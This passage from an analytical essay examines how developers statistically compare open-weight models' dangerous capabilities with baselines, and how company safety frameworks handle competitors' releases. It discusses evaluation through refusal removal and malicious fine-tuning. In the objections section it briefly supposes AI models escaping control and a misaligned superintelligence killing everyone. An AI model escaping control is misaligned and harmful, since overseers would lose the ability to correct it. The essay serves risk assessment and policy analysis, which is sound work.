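This gives 6.8 points for the candidate and 6.9 for the comparator. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(6.8² + 6.9²), or about 9.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 19 points, either way, so the candidate's true lead could be anywhere from −9 to +29 points.

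The calculation treats the 52 questions as a sample from a much larger pool of questions the testers could have asked. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because testers care about the underlying skill, and the particular questions are only a way to measure it.

Adding questions narrows the interval slowly. Tripling the number to 156 independent questions would give an interval of about 11 points either way, so a 10-point lead would still not quite be statistically significant.

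OpenAI's experts did in fact write 156 questions for TroubleshootingBench, three for each of the 52 protocols, although the models' published scores come from one question per protocol. Using all 156 would not have narrowed the interval to 11 points, because questions on the same protocol aren't independent. A model that understands a laboratory technique will tend to get all three right, so the second and third questions add less information than the first. If answers within a group of *m* questions have a correlation of *r*, then:

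effective number of questions = total number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 156 questions give as much information as 78 independent ones, and the interval is about 16 points either way. With a correlation of 1, they give only as much as 52, so the extra questions add no information.

Treating related questions as independent can make a result look much more certain than it is. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks each question in six different wordings and avoids the problem by counting the six as a single unit.

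### Comparing the models question by question

Testers can usually get a narrower interval at no extra cost if both models answered the same questions. Suppose the results break down like this:

| | Comparator right | Comparator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate right | 22 | 9 |
| Candidate wrong | 4 | 17 |

The candidate got 31 questions right (60%) and the comparator 26 (50%). They had the same result on 39 questions, which were too easy or too hard to separate them. The lead comes from the other 13, of which the candidate got 9 right and the comparator 4.

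If *b* is the number of questions that only the candidate got right and *c* the number that only the comparator did:

paired standard error = √( [ (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)² ] / *n* )

The paired standard error is 6.8 points, so the interval is about 13 points either way, instead of 19 without pairing. Pairing narrows the interval more when the two models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. The correlation here is about 0.5. If it were zero, pairing would not have narrowed the interval at all.

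A paired comparison requires both models' results on each question. A developer that has only a comparator's total score from someone else's report can't make one, which is another reason to test both models in the same laboratory.

Asking each question several times also helps because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers, though it doesn't remove the luck of which questions are on the test. In one of Miller's examples, increasing the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 on a 198-question test reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Testers can check how much randomness remains by running the same model twice and comparing the scores, which Kaplan calls a null test. If the comparator's two scores differ by 6 points, a 6-point lead for the candidate is weak evidence of a real difference.

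The gpt-oss study shows why readers should ask how testers calculated an interval. For the cyber tests, Wallace and colleagues resampled each model's attempts at each challenge, but not the challenges themselves, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty about whether other challenges would have given a different result. They also describe the intervals as 95%, but used the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose 90% of the results. Both choices make the intervals too narrow. This matters little for the simulated networks, where every model scored zero without hints, but the gaps between gpt-oss and o3 on the capture-the-flag challenges are less certain than they look.

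### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

A difference is not statistically significant if its 95% interval includes zero. This doesn't show that two models are equally capable, though developers sometimes treat it as evidence that they are, because a very small test would find no significant difference between almost any two models. On the 52-question test, even the 10-point lead isn't significant. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with whether shrunken copies of a model perform as well as the original, commits its author in advance to never treating a failure to find a difference as proof of equivalence.

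To support a claim of similarity, a developer needs a margin, which is the largest gap they would still call "the same". In the procedure given in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), researchers declare the margin before running the test, then calculate the 95% interval for the difference and check whether it lies inside the margin. An equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie within the margin in both directions, while a non-inferiority test checks only one direction.

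Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. For a dangerous ability, the concern is that the new model is much better. The developer therefore has to show that the older open-weight model is non-inferior to the candidate, meaning the upper end of the confidence interval for the candidate's lead is below the margin.

With a margin of 5 points, significance and non-inferiority can come apart:

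| Candidate's lead | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Lead shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −10 to +16 | No | No |
| +1 | −2 to +4 | No | Yes |
| +3 | +1.5 to +4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| +10 | +6 to +14 | Yes | No, it is over 5 points |

A developer could describe both of the first two results as "no significant difference", but only the second is reassuring. The third shows a real lead that is too small to matter by the developer's own standard. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, includes an example of the third. Four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10.

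By this standard, some of the gpt-oss results are weaker than they sound. Wallace and colleagues found the fine-tuned model "within noise" of three open-weight models on the test of long written answers. They give intervals but no margin, so readers can't tell from that phrase how large a lead the test could have missed.

A developer needs a large test to show that a candidate's lead is below a narrow margin. If two models are equally good, both score around 50% and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, about 800 independent questions give an 80% chance of showing that the candidate's lead is under 5 points. If the true lead is 3 points, the developer needs about 4,900 questions, because that is only 2 points below the margin. With 52 questions, even identical scores would not rule out a lead of up to about 14 points.

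Few developers can commission 800 expert questions about dangerous biology. A developer with fewer questions can instead calculate the tightest margin that its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about themselves. With 52 questions, a developer could report that it had ruled out a lead of more than 14 points. This stops the developer from choosing a convenient margin afterwards, but someone still has to decide whether a lead of 14 points would be tolerable.

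### When the best comparator was only lucky

The highest of several existing models' scores is partly due to luck, so it is too high a baseline. The bias is larger on small tests. If the candidate and three existing models are equally able and answer the same 52 questions, with the same correlation of 0.5, the highest of the three existing scores will on average be about 4 points above the candidate's. With twelve existing models, as in Reflection AI's comparison for Beam, the average gap will be about 8 points.

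This makes a release look safer than it is. A candidate that truly leads twelve equal models by 8 points would appear to add nothing.

Public rankings have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that leaderboards tend to overestimate the winning model, and that the order near the top can be close to arbitrary. In one example, each of the two leading models could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 models had overlapping ranges. The paper suggests adjusting scores for selection and grouping models into tiers instead of ranking them individually.

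*Valuing Winners* (2026) reviews several statistical corrections, but a developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing the comparator from other evidence. It could pick the open-weight model with the best record on earlier tests in the same field, name it before the new test begins, and keep it as the main comparator even if another model scores higher. It should still report the other models' scores with their intervals. If another model scores far higher than the comparator, the first choice was probably wrong, and the developer can check by testing both on new questions.

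### Combining benchmarks that disagree

Most developers use more than one test, and the tests often disagree. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought:

| Test | Galleon's lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.5 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| Programming | −3.1 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| Mathematics in several languages | −2.7 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

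Counting wins is a poor way to combine tests. Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of the three tests, and by slightly wider margins than Galleon's one win. But only Galleon's win is statistically significant, because it came on a test with 5,000 questions. One of Dreadnought's wins came on a test with only 164. The other came on a test with 2,500, but these are 250 problems translated into different languages, so they are far from independent.

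Averaging is better, but the result depends on the weights. If the three tests count equally, Galleon trails by 1.1 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.7. If each test counts in proportion to its statistical precision, Galleon leads by 1.3 points, with an interval from +0.1 to +2.5. The second method produces a narrower interval, but it gives most of the weight to mathematics only because that test is long.

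A developer that averages test scores for a dangerous capability should weight each skill by how much lacking it would limit an attacker, and should fix the weights before seeing any scores. An average can also hide a large gain in the one skill that matters. GLM-5.3 led the best earlier open-weight models by 1.2 points at finding known flaws and by 22.2 points at exploiting them. A developer claiming that its model adds little in any area should therefore apply the margin to each test separately.

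Testing each benchmark separately can also produce false alarms. If two models are equally good and take eight independent tests, there is about an 18% chance that the candidate will have a statistically significant lead on at least one. OpenAI used eight biology tests for gpt-oss and reported a significant lead over the other open-weight models only on TroubleshootingBench. That lead is less likely to be chance than the 18% figure suggests, because both the original and the fine-tuned model had it, although both were tested on the same 52 questions. Repeating the test with new protocols would be the best check.

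### From a proxy score to the real task

A harmful project usually has several steps, and a benchmark covers only some of them, so a 10-point lead on the benchmark does not mean that an attacker's chance of success rises by 10 points.

A 10-point lead on the benchmark is compatible with very different amounts of uplift, including none. Suppose a project has five steps, and an attacker using the existing model has an independent 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If the candidate raises the chance at one step to 60%, the overall chance rises by a fifth, to 3.8%. If it raises all five to 60%, the overall chance rises two and a half times, to 7.8%. If the project also has a sixth step that the attacker can't complete even with the candidate's help, the overall chance is zero with either model.

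Even the assumption that a better score raises the success rate of one step is doubtful. In the trials described earlier, novices often failed to elicit what the model could do by itself. The project may also depend on materials, money or patience, which no test of a model measures.

### Working one step of a quantitative risk model

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a method for estimating these missing links. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from the risk without language models and then ask how a model of a given ability would change it. Analysts choose a scenario, break it into parts, estimate each part without AI, choose benchmarks that indicate how much AI would help, ask experts to translate benchmark results into new estimates, and combine everything into a total. For misuse, the total is:

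annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The estimate without AI is that 10 criminal groups each launch 200 attacks a year, that each attack has a 6.4% chance of success, and that each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of $102 million a year.

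An attack succeeds only if every step does. One step is execution, which means running the attacker's program on the victim's computers. Murray and colleagues estimate that this step has a 50% chance of success without AI, with a plausible range of 20% to 90%.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers ask experts to suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, and to estimate how often attackers using that model would succeed at a given step of an attack. Nine human experts did this for the ransomware scenario. Because collecting human estimates takes weeks or months, the companion paper also used a language model to play five different security experts. For attackers using the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts put the most likely success rate at the execution step at 61%.

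If nothing else changed, the overall chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 7.8% (6.4 × 61/50), and the annual damage from $102 million to about $125 million. In the full model, AI also affects the other factors. The most likely number of groups rises from 10 to about 12, and the number of attacks per group from 200 to about 215. Together these increase the number of attacks by 29%, which is more than the 22% increase in the chance of success from better execution.

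The $23 million increase is much smaller than the uncertainty around it. If the chance of execution without AI were 20% instead of 50%, the original total would be $41 million, and if it were 90%, the total would be $184 million. To check their method, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve estimates before sending them to an expert reviewer. They told him that some figures might be false but not which ones, and he objected to all three. But when he saw a false figure of 85% for execution, he suggested about 60%, not the original 50%. The false figure may have influenced him, but if he was right, AI hardly improved this step, because the estimate with AI was 61%.

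The simulated experts also gave a slightly lower figure, 60%, for a far more capable AI that could solve every benchmark task. That makes little sense, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates don't always rise with ability as they should. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm from AI than the simulated ones did.

The model also ties each factor to a single benchmark, probably underestimates rare but enormous losses, and doesn't allow for more criminals joining in as success becomes more likely. Murray and colleagues advise against using its exact numbers for decisions. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, where there are far more past cases to learn from than in biology.

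A damage model helps with a release decision mainly because it makes people state their assumptions one at a time. It also shows how to move from a pre-AI baseline to a post-AI one. Suppose attackers succeed at execution 58% of the time with the best existing open-weight model and 61% of the time with the candidate. The annual damage is then $119 million with the existing model and $125 million with the candidate. The new release accounts for $6 million of the $23 million that AI adds over the pre-AI baseline.

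A developer can also work backwards from a tolerable risk to a margin. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set capability thresholds. It argues that they should still base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are unreliable for now. In the ransomware example, a company that accepted at most a 5% increase over the $119 million could let success at execution rise by about 3 points. If experts judged that 5 points on a benchmark corresponded to a 3-point rise in success at execution, the margin would be 5 benchmark points. This figure would be rough, but outsiders could see how it was calculated and dispute any part of it. Their scrutiny is important because, as Koessler and colleagues warn, a risk threshold gives companies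 a reason to produce low risk estimates.

### METR's review and the unpublished criteria

A margin or threshold is much less useful if outsiders don't know what it is. This was METR's main remaining concern in October 2025, after it had reviewed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss. METR classed six of its 17 recommendations as highly urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented five. The sixth asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, with reasons, and METR considered it only partially addressed.

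The criteria mattered because the results were mixed. OpenAI's o3 had scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. It would have been rated High if the rule required beating experts on most tests, but not if it required beating them on every test. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High and then compared gpt-oss against it, so readers who don't know the rule can't check the judgement of either model.

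OpenAI first replied that it makes these decisions by weighing test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

Relying on judgement has some merit, since tests become outdated and a fixed rule may not fit a new one. Internal registration is also better than none because it can stop a company's staff from moving the threshold after they see the scores, but outsiders have no way to confirm that it did. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests updating the thresholds when necessary and sharing them with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

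A developer comparing its model with a baseline should register the whole comparison in advance. It should name the comparator, set a date for checking whether a better one has appeared, describe how it will treat each model, list the tests and their weights, and state the margin and what it will do if the result is inconclusive. If it changes the plan, it should say what it changed and whether it had already seen any scores.

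### A model statement of a result

In the hypothetical example from the start, the candidate scored 58% and the best existing open-weight model 55% on a 200-question test. If the developer fine-tuned both models and their answers had a correlation of 0.5, it could report the result like this:

> We compared our model with Model A, which we named on 2 November 2026 as the strongest open-weight model in this field. On 1 December we checked that nobody had released a stronger one. We removed the refusals from both models, fine-tuned both with the same data and computing budget, and gave both the same tools and one attempt per question. On 200 independent questions about errors in laboratory protocols, our model scored 58% and Model A scored 55%. The lead is 3 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +10, calculated question by question. The result does not show that our model's lead is below the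 5-point margin we published on 2 November, so we are treating it as inconclusive. The test does not measure how much either model would help a person, or the total risk from models of this ability.

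## What to do when existing open models improve

A developer can follow every step of that procedure and still contribute to a large increase in risk, because each release becomes the baseline for the next.

### Six small steps

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 on the 200-question biology test, the same as novices with a search engine in the earlier example. Six developers then each release a model in turn, each scoring 4 points higher than the previous best.

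| Release | Score | Lead over the previous best model | Lead over the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | 38 | +4 | +8 |
| 3 | 42 | +4 | +12 |
| 4 | 46 | +4 | +16 |
| 5 | 50 | +4 | +20 |
| 6 | 54 | +4 | +24 |

The sixth model scores as well as the experts. But if the models' answers have a correlation of 0.5, each developer's lead over the best existing model has a 95% interval of about −3 to +11 points, so all six can truthfully report no significant difference. Comparing the sixth model with the starting one would show a lead of 24 points, with an interval of about +17 to +31.

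Longer tests would not solve the problem. With enough questions, each developer could show that its 4-point lead was real but below the 5-point margin used earlier, so all six releases would pass.

The third column uses a post-AI baseline, which rises with every release, and the fourth uses a fixed one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Williams et al., Centre for the Governance of AI) warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines can make each model look safe while the combined risk gradually becomes unacceptable.

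A baseline can also jump when one model makes a large advance. Comparing GLM-5.3 with existing models clearly shows its 22-point lead on ExploitBench. But if the next developer's model beats GLM-5.3 by 2 points, the same comparison will show only those 2 points, even though the new model will be 32 points ahead of GLM-5.2. Comparing against a rising baseline can therefore flag the first developer to make a large advance, but not the developers who later match it.

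A baseline should include only models that people can already download. Some arguments for near-frontier releases go beyond this by counting capabilities that open models don't have yet. Uren's case against restricting Mythos, for example, relied on open-weight models that had not yet caught up in exploit development. A developer that counted models it expected others to release within months could present even a 22-point jump as only slightly early.

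### Clauses that respond to competitors

Some companies consider other developers' releases when deciding how strongly to protect their own models and how to describe the risk. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Three of those companies have the most detailed provisions, and two have since changed theirs.

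OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability but without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

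Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. However, its conditions are fairly strict, which makes it hard to use for an open release. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its safeguards, so it could rarely claim to be more protective than another open-weight developer. The clause suits a company that has a closed model when a competitor has just released an open one.

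*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is revising the framework. OpenAI could keep, tighten or drop the clause.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause. If another company passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that doing so would add little risk. It would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

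The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 no longer contains that clause, but the company now relies on comparisons with competitors more broadly. It separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Its reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

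If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, the policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

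Under the new policy, comparison with competitors can raise Anthropic's standards as well as lower them. One commitment applies only to models that can largely automate AI research. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall standard, and delay its own models until it can.

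Opinions differ on how large the change was. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional commitment "massive". Anthropic describes the previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Both descriptions omit the May 2025 clause, which had already made the commitment partly conditional. The change was still substantial, because it made an exception for unusual circumstances part of the policy's basic design.

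Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses a different baseline at each of two stages. To decide whether a model has reached a misuse threshold, the company measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. The company reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

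The framework's example of such a comparison uses a model that Google did not make. That would stop the company from citing its own last release to justify the next, though two companies could still take turns citing each other. The framework also allows weaker security for a model's weights if Google DeepMind judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. A Substack review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That matters here because the company both chooses the competing model and decides how much weight to give it.

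Williams and colleagues divide the reasoning behind all such provisions into three steps. A company has to show that the other model is dangerous enough, that the other model's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. They doubt that companies can do this reliably. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic could not tell for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and a company knows much less about a competitor's model than about its own.

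The first two steps are easier when the other model is open-weight, because anyone can test it and remove its refusals. The third is still hard because it depends on whether attackers would use the other model instead, and the company has to decide how much extra risk counts as "meaningful".

Even perfect assessments would not prevent what Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom. If every company may lower its safeguards to just above the weakest in the industry, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. A single release can lower that standard suddenly, whereas in the six-step example it falls slowly.

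Industries with older safety rules also compare new systems with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. That rule becomes stricter as transport gets safer, but for open-weight models it would become looser, because the best existing model keeps getting more dangerous.

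### Objections to marginal risk itself

Some critics reject marginal risk as a basis for decisions. One describes a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's behaviour would not become acceptable if another laboratory turned out to be equally careless.

The moral point is sound, but the example doesn't show that marginal risk is a bad measure. If the two laboratories are independent, the monthly chance of a pandemic is 1% with one of them and 1.99% with both. The second laboratory adds almost a full percentage point, so its marginal risk is still a strong reason to reject it.

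The risk of AI accidents can also add up across models and users. Williams and colleagues note that harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people exposed to it, and that two models, each with a 1% chance of escaping control, could double the risk posed by one. Misuse is different because an attacker may need only one capable model. A developer that cites an existing open-weight model to show that misuse risk is low therefore hasn't shown the same for accidents.

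The same critic also argued that, with three to ten frontier developers, each should account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk, which is far too much if the danger is human extinction. A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligent system that could kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being aligned well enough not to do so. With *n* developers:

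risk of extinction = (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

The risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, about 3% of the total risk rather than a third.

The critic accepted the correction and agreed to edit the essay, but correctly pointed out that the original estimate works better when the risks are smaller. If each developer had a 1% chance of building such a system instead of 80%, the third would add almost exactly a third of the total.

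The commenter called the scenario terrible and was not defending the third developer. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the developers agree to stop, and the greater chance that someone breaks an agreement when more developers are involved.

The example also shows how risk can go unreported. Each of the three developers could take the other two as given and report a marginal risk of 2.88 points. Their reports would add up to 8.64 points, and more than 80 points of the total would go uncounted. If each developer took only the earlier ones as given, the shares would be 72, 14.4 and 2.88 points, which add up to the full 89.28.

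Comparing a candidate with models that are already public is the second kind of accounting. The six leads of 4 points add up to the full 24, so all the risk is counted as long as someone keeps the total. Risk goes uncounted when developers use each other's unreleased models as baselines, or when each reports its own step and nobody adds them up.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. A company that relaxed its safeguards because a competitor had weaker ones could be even worse off, because its earlier safeguards would be evidence that it had foreseen the danger.

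The strongest objection to a rising baseline is that a developer can make its marginal risk as small as it likes by taking smaller steps. Under a 5-point margin, one release that added 24 points would fail, six that added 4 points each might pass, and twenty-four that added 1 point each would certainly pass. Risk also accumulates across developers, so if ten companies each add 1% every month, the total rises by about 10% a month. These are good reasons not to use a rising baseline alone, but the comparison is still useful because a developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know what withholding it would achieve.

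### The case for a rising baseline

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so withholding a new model protects no one if an equally capable model is already public and attackers would use it just as readily. Withholding the new model also deprives researchers, small companies and defenders of whatever benefits it would have offered.

A fixed baseline can't show whether a release improves on the best model attackers can already download. In the example, if a seventh developer released a model that also scored 54, it would be 24 points above the starting score, like the sixth developer's model, but zero points above the best existing model. A rule based only on the fixed baseline would treat the two releases alike, even though only the sixth gave attackers a more capable model.

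The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed historical standards are clear and consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Its members have an obvious commercial interest in this argument. According to Williams and colleagues, the Forum has also warned that marginal comparisons could lead to "risk creep".

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact about downloads. They argue that developers must not justify an open release by comparing it with an earlier one, and call the practice "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Many existing models lack adequate safeguards, so matching them is a poor standard.

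Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge one release or a rule that every developer follows. Suppose release 3 has just come out, with a score of 42, and releases 4, 5 and 6 are due at three-month intervals. If only the fourth developer withholds its model, attackers are 4 points worse off for three months, until release 5 gives them a score of 50. If all three developers withhold their models, attackers stay at 42, 12 points below the 54 they would have had with release 6.

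Each of the three developers can correctly say that withholding its own model would achieve little, but together they are responsible for the whole 12 points. Anthropic gives the same collective action problem as the reason for its new policy.

The calculation probably understates what one developer can achieve alone, because it assumes that the later models would be just as good without the earlier release. Developers can build on published weights, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek R1, and a prominent release makes the next one easier to justify. Withholding a strong model may therefore delay its successors.

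The case for a rising baseline is strongest when the new model is equal to an existing one, but that is hard to establish. On a 200-question test, a developer can't reliably distinguish an equal model from one that is 4 points better. The benefits of an equal model also complicate the argument. People want it because it is cheaper, faster or easier to run, and attackers may want it for the same reasons.

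A developer can reasonably use a rising baseline to argue that withholding its model would achieve little, but not that the resulting level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI seems to accept this distinction. Wallace and colleagues warned in the gpt-oss study that developers must also consider absolute risk. In its clause on competitors, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledges that another developer's release could "significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm being realized in the world".

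### How four rules would treat the six releases

Several methods keep the information in a rising baseline and still account for the total. The table applies four decision rules to the six releases, assuming the scores are exact.

| Rule | Releases allowed | First release stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the best existing model must be under 5 points | All six | None |
| Lead over a fixed starting score of 30 must be under 10 points | 1 and 2 | 3 |
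| All releases together may add at most 10 points | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Score must be below 42, halfway from 30 to the expert score | 1 and 2 | 3 |

The last three rules set almost the same limit. A fixed baseline of 30 plus a permitted increase of 10 is an absolute threshold of 40. The rules differ mainly in what happens when tests change, when risk rises without any increase in the best score, and when another developer has already exceeded the limit.

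#### Report both baselines

The easiest remedy is for every developer to publish both leads. The sixth developer would report "4 points above the best existing model and 24 points above the starting model". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use.

The developer should use a named open-weight model as the fixed reference for the second figure. This makes the figure reproducible, because testers can still run an old open-weight model on a new test. gpt-oss-120b would be a practical choice, since it is fairly small and OpenAI has published results for it after malicious fine-tuning. However, comparing against it would hide any risk that models added before its release in August 2025, so the developer should also report scores for people without AI where they exist.

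This requires testing one more model, with the same elicitation as the others. When a test becomes too easy, the developer would have to run the reference model on the replacement test. Enforcement is unusually simple because outsiders can calculate the total once the weights are public. Government testers such as CAISI and AISI already run many of the necessary comparisons.

Anthropic's policy comes close to this remedy. In its regular risk reports, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is limited. But the policy doesn't require a running total against a fixed model. Reporting alone also wouldn't stop a developer from publishing the 24-point figure and then releasing the model.

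#### Fix the baseline to a year

Some company thresholds already work this way, including OpenAI's for biology. Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline.

A baseline fixed to one year keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed, but it becomes less informative over time. Once every serious open-weight model is far more capable than the tools of 2021, the comparison gives the same result for all of them. The 2021 baseline also becomes harder to recreate in a trial with people.

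The baseline also has to stay fixed when a company revises its policy. If the developers in the example moved their baseline from 30 to 42 after the third release, the sixth model's lead would shrink from 24 points to 12 without any change in the model. Readers of OpenAI's rewritten framework should check whether it still includes the 2021 baseline. A company that moves its baseline should report results against both the old and new baselines for at least one release.

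Companies currently enforce these baselines mostly on themselves. Regulators have a written standard to examine, because OpenAI repeats the 2021 baseline in its Frontier Governance Framework. But OpenAI wrote that standard and expects to update it as models and rules change (OpenAI, 2026).

#### Cap the combined increase

A cap limits how much all releases together may add, either in total or per year. It is the most direct response to accumulation, and it can cover risks that aren't reflected in the best score. Twenty different models that all scored 38 would not raise the best score, but they might still add risk by reaching more people or by working well together.

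The allowance is hard to divide among developers. If the cap is 10 points and the first two developers each release a model that adds 4, the third may add only 2. It would have to withhold a model that also adds 4. Developers would then have a reason to publish early, before others used up the allowance, which could make releases hastier.

A company could cap its own releases, but that would not have helped in the example, where each developer released only one model. An effective cap needs an authority that can measure every release and stop the next one, whatever country it comes from, and no such authority exists. None of the three companies' provisions on competitors includes such a cap, and the critic of marginal risk had not seen anyone propose even a limit on how fast risk may grow.

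A government could still use a cap as a warning. For example, if the best open-weight score rose by more than 10 points in a year, the government could review the defences against that kind of misuse without having to decide which developer was to blame.

#### Set an absolute threshold

Under an absolute threshold, a developer doesn't release a model above a certain level of ability, whatever other models can do. For open-weight models, Raman and colleagues want this level to be well below expert ability, because trained safeguards are easy to remove and estimates of risk are uncertain. They suggest about halfway to expert level.

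A developer has to decide what "halfway" means. The midpoint between the novices' 30 and the experts' 54 is 42, but half of the expert score is 27, which even the starting model exceeds. The developer also has to decide whether to allow for measurement error by comparing the upper end of a score's 95% interval with the threshold. The second model scored 38, but its interval reaches almost 45, so with a threshold of 42 the developer would stop at release 2 instead of release 3.

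Absolute thresholds are in use, mainly for closed models, as when OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra. The red zone proposed by Tse and colleagues is an absolute threshold for open-weight models. Their framework is voluntary, and there is little evidence so far of how developers would behave if a threshold blocked a valuable release.

A careful developer loses the most when other developers ignore the threshold. It gives up the benefits and its influence on the field, while attackers use someone else's model. Anthropic's move away from unilateral commitments suggests that even a company founded with safety as a central aim may not accept these losses indefinitely. Legislators could spread the losses by applying one threshold to every developer, but a national law would not bind developers abroad. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California,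 New York and the EU, so a voluntary threshold may later become a legal one.

### When the baseline is already past the threshold

An absolute threshold is hardest to defend when an existing open-weight model already exceeds it. Suppose the threshold is 42, the best open-weight model scores 54, and a developer has a new model that also scores 54. The threshold forbids releasing the new model, even though the release may add nothing to what is already available. A baseline that rises with the best open-weight model allows the release, but it would also allow a later model that scores slightly higher.

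A reasonable compromise is to keep the threshold and treat such a release as an exception that the developer has to justify. The developer should compare its model only with models that are already public and show that, with the same elicitation for both, its model's lead is below a narrow margin. The exception should cover a model that matches the existing level, not one that exceeds it by 4 points, since otherwise the six steps start again from 54.

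The developer could adopt two conditions from existing policies. It should announce that it is making an exception, as OpenAI's clause requires, and people outside the ordinary chain of command should have to approve the exception, as at Anthropic. Neither condition would stop a determined company, but both would leave a record that outsiders could use to count how often it makes exceptions.

Withholding further models can't lower the risk, because the model that scores 54 will remain available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For open weights, that mostly means strengthening defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing software flaws faster. These defences take time to build, so governments and developers should start when the running total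 begins to climb, several releases before the score reaches expert level.
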